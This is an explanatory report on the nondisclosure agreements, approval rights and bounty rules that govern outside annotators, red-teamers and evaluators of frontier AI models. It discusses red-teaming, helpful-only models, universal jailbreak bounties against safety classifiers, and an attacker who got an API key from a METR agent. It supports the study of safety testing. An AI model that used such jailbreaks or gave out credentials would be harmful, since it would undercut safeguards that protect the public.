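# Nondisclosure agreements for expert annotators, red-teamers and outside testers of frontier AI models

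## Which outside experts work on frontier models, and what is a nondisclosure agreement?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, rely on outsiders to help train and test them. For example, a cardiologist grades a model's answers about chest pain, a chemist tries to get it to describe a dangerous synthesis, and a research organisation measures its capabilities shortly before release. The company usually asks these outsiders to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) before they see anything. An NDA is a contract, or part of one, in which a person promises not to reveal or misuse information received from another party.

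Red-teamers try to make a model fail or misbehave, at its developer's request, so that the developer can learn the model's weaknesses. In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, invited specialists in more than two dozen fields, from chemistry and healthcare to law and child safety, to join its Red Teaming Network, a pool of testers it could call on. It required no experience with AI, paid members for each project, and told them the work might take as little as five to ten hours a year. In the public FAQ, OpenAI told applicants that the work takes place under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), "though we have historically published many of our red teaming findings". Elsewhere in the call, it said that membership would not stop anyone from publishing their own research, but that projects often come with NDAs or stay confidential indefinitely.

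The reassurance in that FAQ covers what OpenAI publishes, not what the tester may publish. For example, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that red-teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature uncovered cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's own voice. OpenAI chose the wording and timing when it disclosed the problem in GPT-4o's system card, the safety document it issues with a model. A tester under the kind of NDA that OpenAI mentioned to applicants could not have announced the problem first.

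### The kinds of work, and who contracts with whom

An annotator writes, labels or grades model answers, which the developer then uses for training or testing. Annotators often work through a data vendor, a company that recruits specialists and sells their work to AI developers. In that case, the developer's contract binds the vendor to secrecy, and the vendor's contract binds the annotator on similar terms (British lawyers call the second contract a back-to-back agreement). An annotator can therefore spend months on a model whose developer she has never dealt with and perhaps cannot name. The non-public material she sees typically consists of prompts and answers, some perhaps from an unreleased model, and the grading instructions. Those instructions can also be sensitive, since they show how the developer wants its model to behave.

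In the Red Teaming Network, paid specialists deal directly with the developer. Ahmad and colleagues list four versions of a system that a red-teamer might receive, depending on the stage of the work: an early snapshot without safety measures, a version with some of them, a nearly finished version with safeguards on both the model and the surrounding software, and the product already in public use. Once the product is public, the model is not secret, but the red-teamer's instructions may be, because they can include known limitations and the risks the developer most wants tested.

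Red-teamers also produce material for the developer. OpenAI asks each of them to record findings, usually in a set format that includes the prompt, the model's output, the type of harm and a risk rating. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from the red-teamers' own, then built automated safety tests from the result. The testers' writing becomes part of the developer's test suite, and a contract may treat it as confidential along with the model.

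In **expert probing**, specialists try tasks from their own field on a model and fill in surveys about how it did. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contrasts this with red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards. For two releases, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. The experts devised their own biological scenarios, worked through them from start to finish, and scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated beginner materially closer to competent laboratory work, which a fixed list of test questions may not capture.

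OpenAI counts such probing among its third-party assessments, whose participants sign NDAs. It offers all of them compensation, and no payment depends on the result. These experts may see a helpful-only model, which is more sensitive than an early product. OpenAI does not plan to sell such a model, so the release of GPT-5 did not make its helpful-only version public.

**Evaluation by organisations.** In this case the developer contracts with an outside evaluator, an organisation independent of it, and the evaluator answers for its own staff. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 that it had carried out under what it called a "standard NDA". OpenAI gave it access to:

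- the final checkpoint (the saved state of the finished model) and a "railfree" version, a name that suggests one without the usual guardrails;
- the raw chain of thought, meaning the unedited text in which the model works through a problem before it answers;
- a guide for outside testers on setting up OpenAI's Codex software;
- updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company. Such an arrangement need not involve payment. METR states on its website that it accepts no compensation for this work, although developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have supplied it with access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use of a model).

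Some organisations review a developer's methods without running their own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors its methods and results, and changed the final procedure after their comments. The assessors learned a good deal about how OpenAI conducts its tests, which would interest a competitor.

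Government bodies also test models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The American centre received early access to ChatGPT Agent and later found two new security flaws in it.

How much an outside organisation sees varies a great deal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They add that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

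An **embedded evaluator** is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. This arrangement is new. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in October 2026 that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same view of internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture.

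A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. OpenAI offers assessors more than the use of a model. Its list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs.

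Some researchers doubt that "embedded" evaluators have the same access as employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff whom it has not approved in advance.

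### How an NDA works

When a virologist tests an unreleased model under an NDA, the agreement's opening definition of confidential information largely determines what she must keep secret. The contract can define this far more broadly than trade secrets, which the law protects even without a contract. A trade secret must have economic value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. Confidential information might include the model's answers, the virologist's own notes or the fact that the project exists. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, it also includes the terms of the agreement.

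An NDA also normally sets a permitted use, which is the only purpose the recipient may use the information for. Here, that purpose is the testing project. This duty is separate from keeping the information secret, so the virologist breaks the agreement if she applies a confidential testing method in her next consulting job, even if she tells nobody what she saw.

Some nondisclosure agreements lapse after a fixed number of years, others protect trade secrets for as long as they remain secret, and some have no end date. Duration matters more in AI than in slower-moving fields because a model may be obsolete well before a two-year term ends.

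NDAs usually exempt information that is already public, that the recipient knew beforehand, or that she lawfully obtained from someone else. Once the developer has released the model, the virologist can normally discuss what any user can observe. Whether she can also discuss what the earlier snapshot did depends on the wording. Most agreements also allow compelled disclosure, meaning disclosure that a subpoena, court order or law requires, often on condition that she warns the developer first so it can ask a judge to limit the disclosure. This exception does not cover a letter she chooses to send to a regulator. To send one, she needs a carve-out, which is a clause exempting such reports from the duty of secrecy, or a statute that protects her regardless of the contract.

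If an expert breaks the agreement, the developer can ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding her to publish or continue publishing. Speed matters to the developer because no court can make a published fact secret again. The developer can also sue for damages, money that compensates for its loss, though the amount can be hard to determine. In some cases, the wronged party has been able to choose damages based on either the profits it would have made if the other side had kept its promise or the price it would have charged to release the other side from that promise.

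Without going to court, a developer or vendor may also stop paying her, if the contract allows it, or decline to invite her again. For an organisation such as METR, which takes no payment but cannot study unreleased models without the developers' cooperation, losing future access is plausibly the more serious threat.

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA as written. In 2010 the English High Court found that a confidentiality agreement with the photocopier maker Ricoh was broader than reasonably necessary to protect commercial information, and held it unenforceable under European competition law. An expert who relies on this argument takes a risk, though, because she won't know whether the court agrees until after she has spoken.

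### Terms that resemble an NDA

Several other terms can sit in the same document as an NDA, or beside it, and restrict different things.

A non-disparagement clause forbids derogatory statements about the other party, even those based on public information. Under such a clause, the virologist could get into trouble for calling the released product careless, even if she relied only on what every customer can see. Under an NDA alone, she could say so as long as she revealed nothing confidential.

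An exclusivity clause restricts whom an outside expert can work for. It might bar her from testing a competitor's model during the project or for some months after it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and evaluators discussing whether staff embedded at one developer should be barred from working at another at the same time. An NDA contains no such ban, although its limits on how she may use confidential information can make working for a rival awkward.

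An approval right is a developer's contractual power to refuse publication of a report, and it can extend beyond protecting secrets. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But METR told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. A redaction right is narrower because it lets the developer remove specified confidential details but not control the rest of the text.

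Terms of use are the conditions people accept when they open an account with an online service. They govern conduct on the service, for instance by banning attempts to get around its safeguards, and the usual penalty for breaking them is a closed account. The developer shares no secrets with account holders, so a physician who tests a public chatbot through an ordinary account has usually signed no NDA and can publish the answers, though she may have broken the terms of use to get them.

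After a project ends, an expert may want to speak publicly about what she found, in a journal or to a reporter. She may want to inform a government, either because a legislature has asked her to testify or because she thinks a regulator ought to know. She may also want to work on another developer's models, using skills that she cannot easily separate from what she learned under the first contract.

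## What do the published contract terms say, clause by clause?

On 19 November 2025, OpenAI published three paragraphs of "illustrative excerpts" from its contracts with third parties who assess models before release. The excerpts are in the appendix to its post on external testing. OpenAI did not say that every assessor signs a contract with this exact wording, or that annotators and ordinary red-teamers sign anything similar.

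The paragraphs seem to come from at least two templates. The first two call the outside expert "Supplier" and protect "Confidential Information". The third uses "Researcher" once and "Receiving Party" elsewhere, and it refers to "Proprietary Information". OpenAI also left out some of the contract text. The first paragraph opens with a bracketed ellipsis, and the third consists of exceptions to "the foregoing", a duty of secrecy that the company did not publish. This section calls the first two paragraphs the supplier terms and the third the researcher terms, though nobody outside OpenAI can be sure that the first two belong to a single contract.

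### Permission to publish

The supplier terms begin by allowing the expert to use her "work product" for research, academic publication, science or teaching. The excerpts don't define "work product", but it presumably means whatever she creates or discovers during the project, such as test questions, scores, notes and a final report. She either "retains" this right or OpenAI licenses it back to her, which suggests that in some contracts OpenAI owns what she writes.

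Three conditions apply:

- the use must not be commercial;
- it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand;
- she must submit it to OpenAI and obtain written approval before "any publication or disclosure".

The word "and" joins these conditions, so all three apply. Removing every secret from a paper satisfies the second condition but not the third. Suppose a virologist writes an article about designing good test questions for biologists that contains nothing about any OpenAI model. If she developed the method during the project, she still needs OpenAI's approval to publish it. She probably also needs approval to give a talk to her own department, because a talk is a disclosure.

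It is less clear whether the terms permit an interview with a newspaper. They do not list journalism among the permitted purposes, and "educational" would have to be read very broadly to cover it.

In the post, OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it links to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after such a review. But the printed clause includes neither purpose, and it sets no deadline for a reply and no grounds for refusal. As the clause is worded, OpenAI could reject an accurate paper that reveals no secrets, or not reply at all. An expert would have to sue to find out whether a court would hold the company to a duty of good faith, which could depend on the law governing the contract.

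Review for accuracy gives the developer a say over matters of judgement as well as secrets. For example, a virologist and the developer may disagree about whether a model's answer would really help a novice in a laboratory.

The researcher terms are more generous about publication. They exempt information in a non-commercial research or academic publication from the duty of secrecy if either OpenAI has approved it in writing or it results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. An academic who tests the released product under these terms can therefore publish her results without asking, while an expert who does the same tests as part of her project under the supplier terms has to ask.

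### What counts as confidential

The supplier terms define confidential information in three parts. The first is any information about OpenAI that the expert receives or gains access to through the work, including its business, finances, products, customers, suppliers, technology and research. The information does not have to be marked "confidential", so an engineer's remark on a call would qualify.

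The second part is the expert's own work product, and it conflicts with her right to publish. If all her work product is confidential, and a publication may not disclose confidential information, then she cannot publish any of that work without OpenAI's written consent. The publication paragraph describes confidential information more narrowly, as including non-public models, their outputs and any work product that she created or discovered by using them. That description would be largely redundant if all work product were confidential anyway, so the expert's lawyer could argue that her work on released models is not confidential. OpenAI's lawyer would point out that the description begins "includes without limitation", so its list is not exhaustive.

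The argument changes little for publication, which needs approval on either reading, but it matters more for reuse. The supplier terms forbid her to use confidential information for anything except her services to OpenAI, so if a scoring sheet she wrote herself is confidential, she may have trouble using it for her next client.

The third part is the terms and conditions of the agreement. If a reporter asks the virologist whether OpenAI can veto her paper, she can't show him the clause. OpenAI has now published some of the agreement's wording, and she can discuss that wording like anyone else, but confirming that her own contract contains it would still reveal a term. The rule also makes it hard for two experts to compare their contracts. The published paragraphs make no exception for showing the contract to a lawyer, although a complete contract may well have one.

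The supplier terms contain the usual exclusions for information that is public, already known or lawfully obtained elsewhere. The virologist can therefore keep teaching a laboratory technique she has known for years, even if the model described it to her during a test. She bears the burden of proving that she already knew it, so dated notes would help.

The researcher terms add an exclusion for information that the recipient's staff or affiliates develop independently without having had access to OpenAI's material. A university with several laboratories might use this. It doesn't help someone working alone, because once she has seen the material, she can't develop anything without having had access to it.

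The expert must also protect the confidential information she holds, and the supplier terms call for "implementing and enforcing procedures" against unauthorised use or disclosure. This can be a lot of work for an organisation. METR (2026) describes a policy that sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. Only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, including its capabilities, its developer and the timing of the evaluation, and they refer to it by a codename. A physician who does ten hours of testing from home presumably has to do much less, because the contract requires what is "reasonably necessary".

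### Models that never come out

The supplier terms define a non-public model as any OpenAI model, "including versions and snapshots thereof", that the company has not released to the general public by the date on which the expert proposes to publish.

The choice of date can help her, because a model that was secret when she tested it in March may be public by the time her paper is ready in September. This part of the definition would then no longer cover the model's outputs. She would not have to ask OpenAI to release a secret, though she would still need approval for the paper.

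The reference to snapshots disadvantages the tester. A developer may give testers several versions of a model and release only the last. If a tester finds a dangerous answer and OpenAI retrains the model to prevent it, the public receives a different version from the one that gave the answer. The findings that matter most to safety, those that led the developer to change something, are therefore the most likely to remain confidential, though OpenAI can still describe them in a system card.

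Helpful-only models raise the same problem. The phrase "released to the general public" is also unclear for a model that a company offers only to selected customers. Read literally, it means such a model stays non-public even if thousands of people use it.

### Two years, trade secrets and court orders

Under the researcher terms, the duty of secrecy ends for any piece of information two years after its disclosure. Each item has its own two-year period, so if OpenAI sends the virologist a guide in March and test results in May, she can discuss the guide two months before the results. The supplier terms, as printed, set no end date for the duty of secrecy.

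The two-year limit does not apply to trade secrets, which remain protected for as long as they are trade secrets. The model's weights and training methods would be obvious candidates, but it is less clear that a single bad answer would qualify. OpenAI could argue that competitors would learn something valuable from the way its model failed, and the expert could reply that a flaw in a snapshot nobody has run for two years has no economic value. The contract does not specify who would settle this dispute, so if the expert decides that the answer is no longer a trade secret, she publishes it at her own risk.

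After the two years she may repeat what she learned, but the paragraph opens with "Without granting any right or license", so she does not gain permission to copy OpenAI's software or use its patents.

The last sentence of the researcher terms allows compelled disclosure, provided that the expert makes "diligent reasonable efforts" to limit the disclosure, seeks confidential treatment or a protective order (a court's instruction to keep evidence out of public view), and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. The expert therefore has to tell OpenAI about the demand, because the company can't take part in a proceeding it doesn't know about. The supplier terms that OpenAI published do not mention compelled disclosure. This omission is probably less serious than it looks, because a private contract does not normally excuse anyone from obeying a court.

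### A virologist finds a dangerous answer

Suppose that on 3 March the virologist tests an unreleased checkpoint and gets an answer that would help a beginner past a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. She wants to tell people that the model gave such an answer, without publishing the answer itself. OpenAI retrains the model and in June releases a version that refuses the question. The table shows what she could say without OpenAI's permission under each template, assuming the unpublished parts of the contract don't change what she is allowed to say.

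| When | Supplier terms | Researcher terms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March, the day after the test | Nothing about the answer | Nothing about the answer |
| June, after the release of the changed version | Nothing about the March answer; project results on the released version also need approval | Results from the released version, in a non-commercial research or academic publication; nothing about the March answer |
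| Two years after the test | Still nothing about the March answer | The March answer, unless it is a trade secret |

On 4 March, both templates make the model's answer and her note about it confidential. The supplier terms cover the answer as output of a non-public model and the note as work product. The researcher terms exempt results from public versions, but this version is not public. Neither template distinguishes between the fact that the model gave a dangerous answer and the recipe in that answer. She may discuss both with OpenAI, and she may still express, in general terms, the views on AI and virology she held before the project began.

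By June the public has a model that refuses the question, and anyone with an account can report the refusal. The researcher terms let the virologist publish it too, but they expressly bar her, "for the avoidance of doubt", from adding that the model gave a different answer in March. That comparison would show readers how much depended on the final round of training.

She might try to get around the supplier terms by opening an ordinary account and running a new test in her own time. That test would probably fall outside the project, so its results would not be work product. But if she chose the question because she remembered the checkpoint's failure, OpenAI could say she was using confidential information for a purpose other than the project. A colleague who had never worked for OpenAI could ask the same question without that risk.

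If the retraining fails and the released model still gives the dangerous answer, any user can obtain the information, and the virologist has a good argument that it has become public through no fault of hers. She can then say what the product does today. She may not be able to say that she warned OpenAI about it in March, because her warning was part of the project and nobody has made it public.

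The templates also differ on whether she can disclose the March answer after two years. If the researcher terms apply and the answer is not a trade secret, she can describe it anywhere, including in a book she sells, because the two-year exception has no non-commercial condition. If the supplier terms apply, she remains under the same restrictions as on 4 March until OpenAI either agrees to disclosure or releases the old checkpoint. OpenAI has little reason to release a model that it retrained because it was dangerous.

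### Bounty programmes

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws. Several bounties for AI models concern biology and seek universal jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to answer a whole range of questions it should refuse. The published secrecy rules for these bounties are in some respects stricter than those for testing unreleased models, even though participants often attack a model that customers already use.

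Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that defeats its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen Claude's conversations for dangerous material. Participants sign an NDA, and then get free access to a copy that matches the model and filters on the company's most advanced live system. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without express permission they may not disclose:

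- any jailbreak or vulnerability, "even resolved ones";
- the test questions;
- details of the filters and other safeguards;
- information about the models under test;
- the names of other participants;
- anything else related to the programme.

These rules bar participants from disclosing a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it, and they set no waiting period after the fix that would end the restriction. Anthropic may share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything further. The rules come from a summary page for applicants, and the agreement participants sign may contain more terms.

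OpenAI's rule is "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." (A completion is a model's answer.) OpenAI (2025) used that sentence for a biology bounty in July 2025, and OpenAI (2025) repeated it for GPT-5 the following month. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) also included it, and offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer five biosafety questions in the desktop version of Codex. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and still required participants to sign an NDA.

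The word "completions" includes answers from a product already on the market. Under the researcher terms, the virologist could publish GPT-5.5's answer to a biology question in a journal without asking anyone. If she joined the bounty and asked the same question there, the NDA would cover both the question and the answer.

"Findings" is just as broad, since it includes failed attacks. A participant who spent a month attacking the safeguards without breaking them would have useful evidence that they work, but she would need to check her NDA before telling anyone. OpenAI does not explain in its announcements whether participants can ask for permission to publish, or when the duty of confidentiality ends.

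### Contracts with evaluation organisations

In October 2026 Reuters reported that it had seen a contract between an AI developer and a firm that evaluates models. Reuters said the wording can bar the firm from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. It did not name either party, give the date of the contract or quote the clause.

As Reuters describes it, the clause resembles the second condition in OpenAI's supplier terms. It is narrower than the third, because a firm that kept confidential information out of its report would not need consent. The size of that difference depends on how the clause defines confidential information, which Reuters did not report. If the definition includes the firm's own work product, as OpenAI's does, the firm would need consent to publish almost any report on its work.

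OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Its supplier terms of November 2025, however, require written approval for every publication. OpenAI may have changed its contracts since then, or it may have been speaking only of the embedded evaluators it was negotiating with. Outsiders cannot tell which until it publishes a newer contract.

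Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, while for new firms it kept the right to comment on reports and approve them. Two days later it set this out as three levels of access. Reuters reported that evaluators at the first level, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can demand redactions, which they may challenge in public. The third level, which includes METR, adds employee-like access and has similar publication rights. Anthropic therefore gives the most freedom to publish to the organisations with the most access, whereas OpenAI's supplier terms apply the tightest secrecy to the most sensitive models.

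The scope of a redaction right also depends on its wording. According to Reuters's summary of Anthropic's announcement, the company can require "narrowly defined" redactions of METR's work. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. METR did have the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, a right that does not appear in OpenAI's printed excerpts.

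Anthropic has gone further for companies that use an unreleased model to examine their own software. Project Glasswing gives a few dozen organisations, among them Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan, controlled access to Mythos, which is good at finding security flaws. At first, partners had to keep their findings within the programme. Anthropic changed the rule in May 2026. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that they may now tell other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, maintainers of open-source software, the media and the public. Quartz (2026) adds that partners may share at their own discretion and may reveal that they take part. They must still follow responsible disclosure norms, which give the owner of faulty software time to repair it before the details become public.

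So a developer can let outsiders publish results from a non-public model without approving each one. But the comparison with safety testing is imperfect. Glasswing partners mostly report flaws in operating systems or browsers, which may embarrass the software's owner but reveal little about Mythos. The virologist found a flaw in the model itself, and neither news account makes clear whether a Glasswing partner could publish that kind of flaw.

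### What the public cannot see

OpenAI has not published a complete tester agreement. The published clauses don't show how long the company may take to decide on an approval, what happens if it never answers, which country's or state's law applies, or what an expert owes if she breaks the agreement. They also don't show who signs which template. An independent physician and a nonprofit with its own lawyers might receive the same supplier terms, or the nonprofit might have negotiated most of them away.

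The missing text could also favour the expert. None of the three paragraphs contains an exception for reporting a danger to a regulator, but OpenAI chose them to illustrate its rules on publication and confidentiality, and an exception could easily be elsewhere in the contract. The same is true of the bounty rules, which summarise agreements that applicants see only later, and of the contract that Reuters saw. To find out whether she may write to a regulator, an expert has to read the agreement she signed, including any separate policies it incorporates.

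## Why do developers ask for secrecy, and which clauses do their reasons support?

In the post that contains its contract excerpts, OpenAI says that assessors sign NDAs so that it can share non-public information with them, and that it reviews their publications to protect that information and check the facts. Researchers who study the security of model testing add that thieves can steal secrets from outsiders, and that an outsider's findings can help someone misuse a model. These are good reasons for some secrecy, but none supports every clause in the excerpts.

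### Methods and products that rivals could copy

A developer spends heavily on a model for months before it earns anything. During that time, competitors would like to know what the model can do, when it will come out and how the developer trained it, and an outside tester may learn some of this. METR (2026) sorts the company data it handles into four categories, and the most sensitive includes architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

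Competitors can benefit without stealing the model itself. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the risk of "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model. The paper reflects the views of 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, and draws mainly on three online workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the project.

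Its main result is a matrix that relates types of access to types of risk. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary means of causing the harm, "medium" that it meaningfully helps, and "low" that it contributes little or indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this:

| What the outsider can do or see | Theft of the model | Capability reconstruction | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
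|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read the outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals, such as its weights | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| See training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| See test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

A physician or virologist who tests a model usually has the first kind of access. The medium rating for theft reflects the risk of distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Distillation takes systematic, large-scale querying, so a specialist who types in a few hundred questions poses little risk.

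The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their examples are unrelated to outside evaluation. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the whole model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

### Thieves who never signed an NDA

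In March 2026, attackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting software to AI models. Mercor, a data vendor that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists for customers including OpenAI and Anthropic, was one of the victims. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, confirms that an intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data, including personal information. The copy on the Massachusetts government's website leaves a blank where the letter named the kinds of information.

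Mercor (2026) said that the breach affected the sensitive information of "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraud. But the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records (Nolan, 2026). The group published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the group's claims.

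Developers mainly worried that the thieves had their training data or details of their projects. Nolan described reports of this as unconfirmed. Mercor later said that the effect on customer data was limited because many customers run the work on their own platforms, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. That doesn't rule out the thieves having some of it. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that in early April Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. Teiss reports that Meta later ended the work after a security review.

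On 31 August 2026 METR disclosed two of its own security incidents. In the first, in March, a researcher who had no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A bug in the software silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key (the password that lets a program use a developer's models) and used METR's account for three weeks. The key worked only on public models. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free, and METR didn't notice at first because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing.

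The second incident was a sustained attack on METR that began in early May, possibly to get access to frontier models. METR learned from a tip-off that it was a target. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and probed METR's public websites. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query its evaluations database, which contained some output from sensitive models by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR believes that they did not discover the flaw and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

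These events support the developers' claim that outsiders hold things worth stealing. But the attackers hadn't signed a contract, and a ban on publishing would not have stopped them. Other contract terms might have reduced the damage. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require evaluators to delete data, report breaches promptly and give up access on a fixed date, along with a security check before access begins.

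An expert who announces that she has an unreleased model on her laptop becomes a target for thieves, so developers are justified in requiring her to keep her access secret while she has it. That reason is much weaker once she has returned the laptop and deleted the files.

### Dangerous answers and test questions

Publishing some findings could harm the public as well as the developer. If a model explains how to get past a difficult step in growing a virus, a paper that reproduces the explanation makes it public. A working jailbreak is dangerous too, at least until the developer fixes the flaw. Hurel and colleagues warn that results can reveal a model's known weaknesses and its defences. They propose that testers report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, and that this duty come with legal protection for good-faith research.

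Some details stay dangerous longer than others. Once a developer fixes a jailbreak, it poses little danger unless it also works on other models. A recipe for growing a virus stays dangerous even after the developer retrains the model, so its age doesn't make it safe to publish. Neither case requires experts to keep the failure itself secret, because they can usually report that the model failed without teaching anyone how to repeat it.

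Test questions also need to be kept secret, because once a question and its answer are on the internet, developers may collect them with other training text. A later model can then score well by remembering the answer, so the test no longer measures ability and someone has to write a new one.

The test questions often belong to the evaluator, though. OpenAI assessed GPT-5 with the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed. In such a case, SecureBio needs a promise of confidentiality at least as much as OpenAI does. OpenAI says it offers assessors "zero-data retention where needed", which normally means that a company does not store the prompts it receives. A contract could also forbid the developer to train on those prompts.

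### Errors in reports

An outside tester can get the facts wrong. She may have a few days with a model that the developer's staff have studied for months, and she may blame the model for a failure caused by her own setup. Other scientists can't catch the mistake by repeating the test, because they don't have the model. A false claim that a new product helps terrorists could do serious damage before anyone corrects it.

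That is a strong argument for letting the developer read a draft, but a weaker one for letting it reject the draft, because the developer can also be wrong and has more to lose from an unwelcome conclusion. METR showed the post about its security incidents to several of the AI companies it works with before publication, and made minor wording changes in response.

After outsiders reviewed its methods for testing gpt-oss, OpenAI publicly recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the rest. An evaluator could do the same with a developer's corrections, and the developer could publish a reply if it was still dissatisfied.

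### More secrecy in exchange for more access

The developers' most practical argument is that outsiders would see less without an NDA. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that it intends to release, and it offers helpful-only models or non-public information when an evaluation needs them. A company would probably not offer these to people who were free to repeat everything they saw. Hurel and colleagues describe the same problem across the industry, where developers restrict access because of security concerns and evaluators then lack the information they need.

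There is good evidence that developers will share a lot under a duty of secrecy that does not include a veto. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used those models. METR first wrote each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR might disclose, but METR says they "had no editorial control".

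So four large developers gave deep access even though they could not reject the report. But this was a pilot with one evaluator, METR, which had already spent years working with developers. The companies might not accept the same terms from an unknown physician. Nobody seems to have compared what developers share under different contracts, so any estimate of how much more access testers get by accepting more secrecy is a guess.

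### The narrowest clause for each reason

The table below pairs each reason with the narrowest clause that would meet it. The pairings are this report's analysis, and no developer has endorsed them.

| Reason | Narrowest clause that meets it | What it does not support by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets and unreleased products | Secrecy for listed items, such as weights, training methods and release dates; product plans come off the list at release | Treating all of the expert's own work as confidential |
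| Theft from outsiders | Security rules, deletion of data, prompt notice of a breach, secrecy about current access | Limits on what she may conclude |
| Dangerous detail | Redaction of the recipe; for a jailbreak, a delay until the developer has had time to fix it | Secrecy about the contract's terms, or a veto over the conclusion that the model is dangerous |
| Test questions | Secrecy for the questions and answers, binding on both sides | Secrecy about scores |
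| Factual errors | A right to read the draft by a deadline and to publish a reply | A right to refuse publication |
| Wider access | Whichever of these clauses the particular information requires | A veto over work that contains none of that information |

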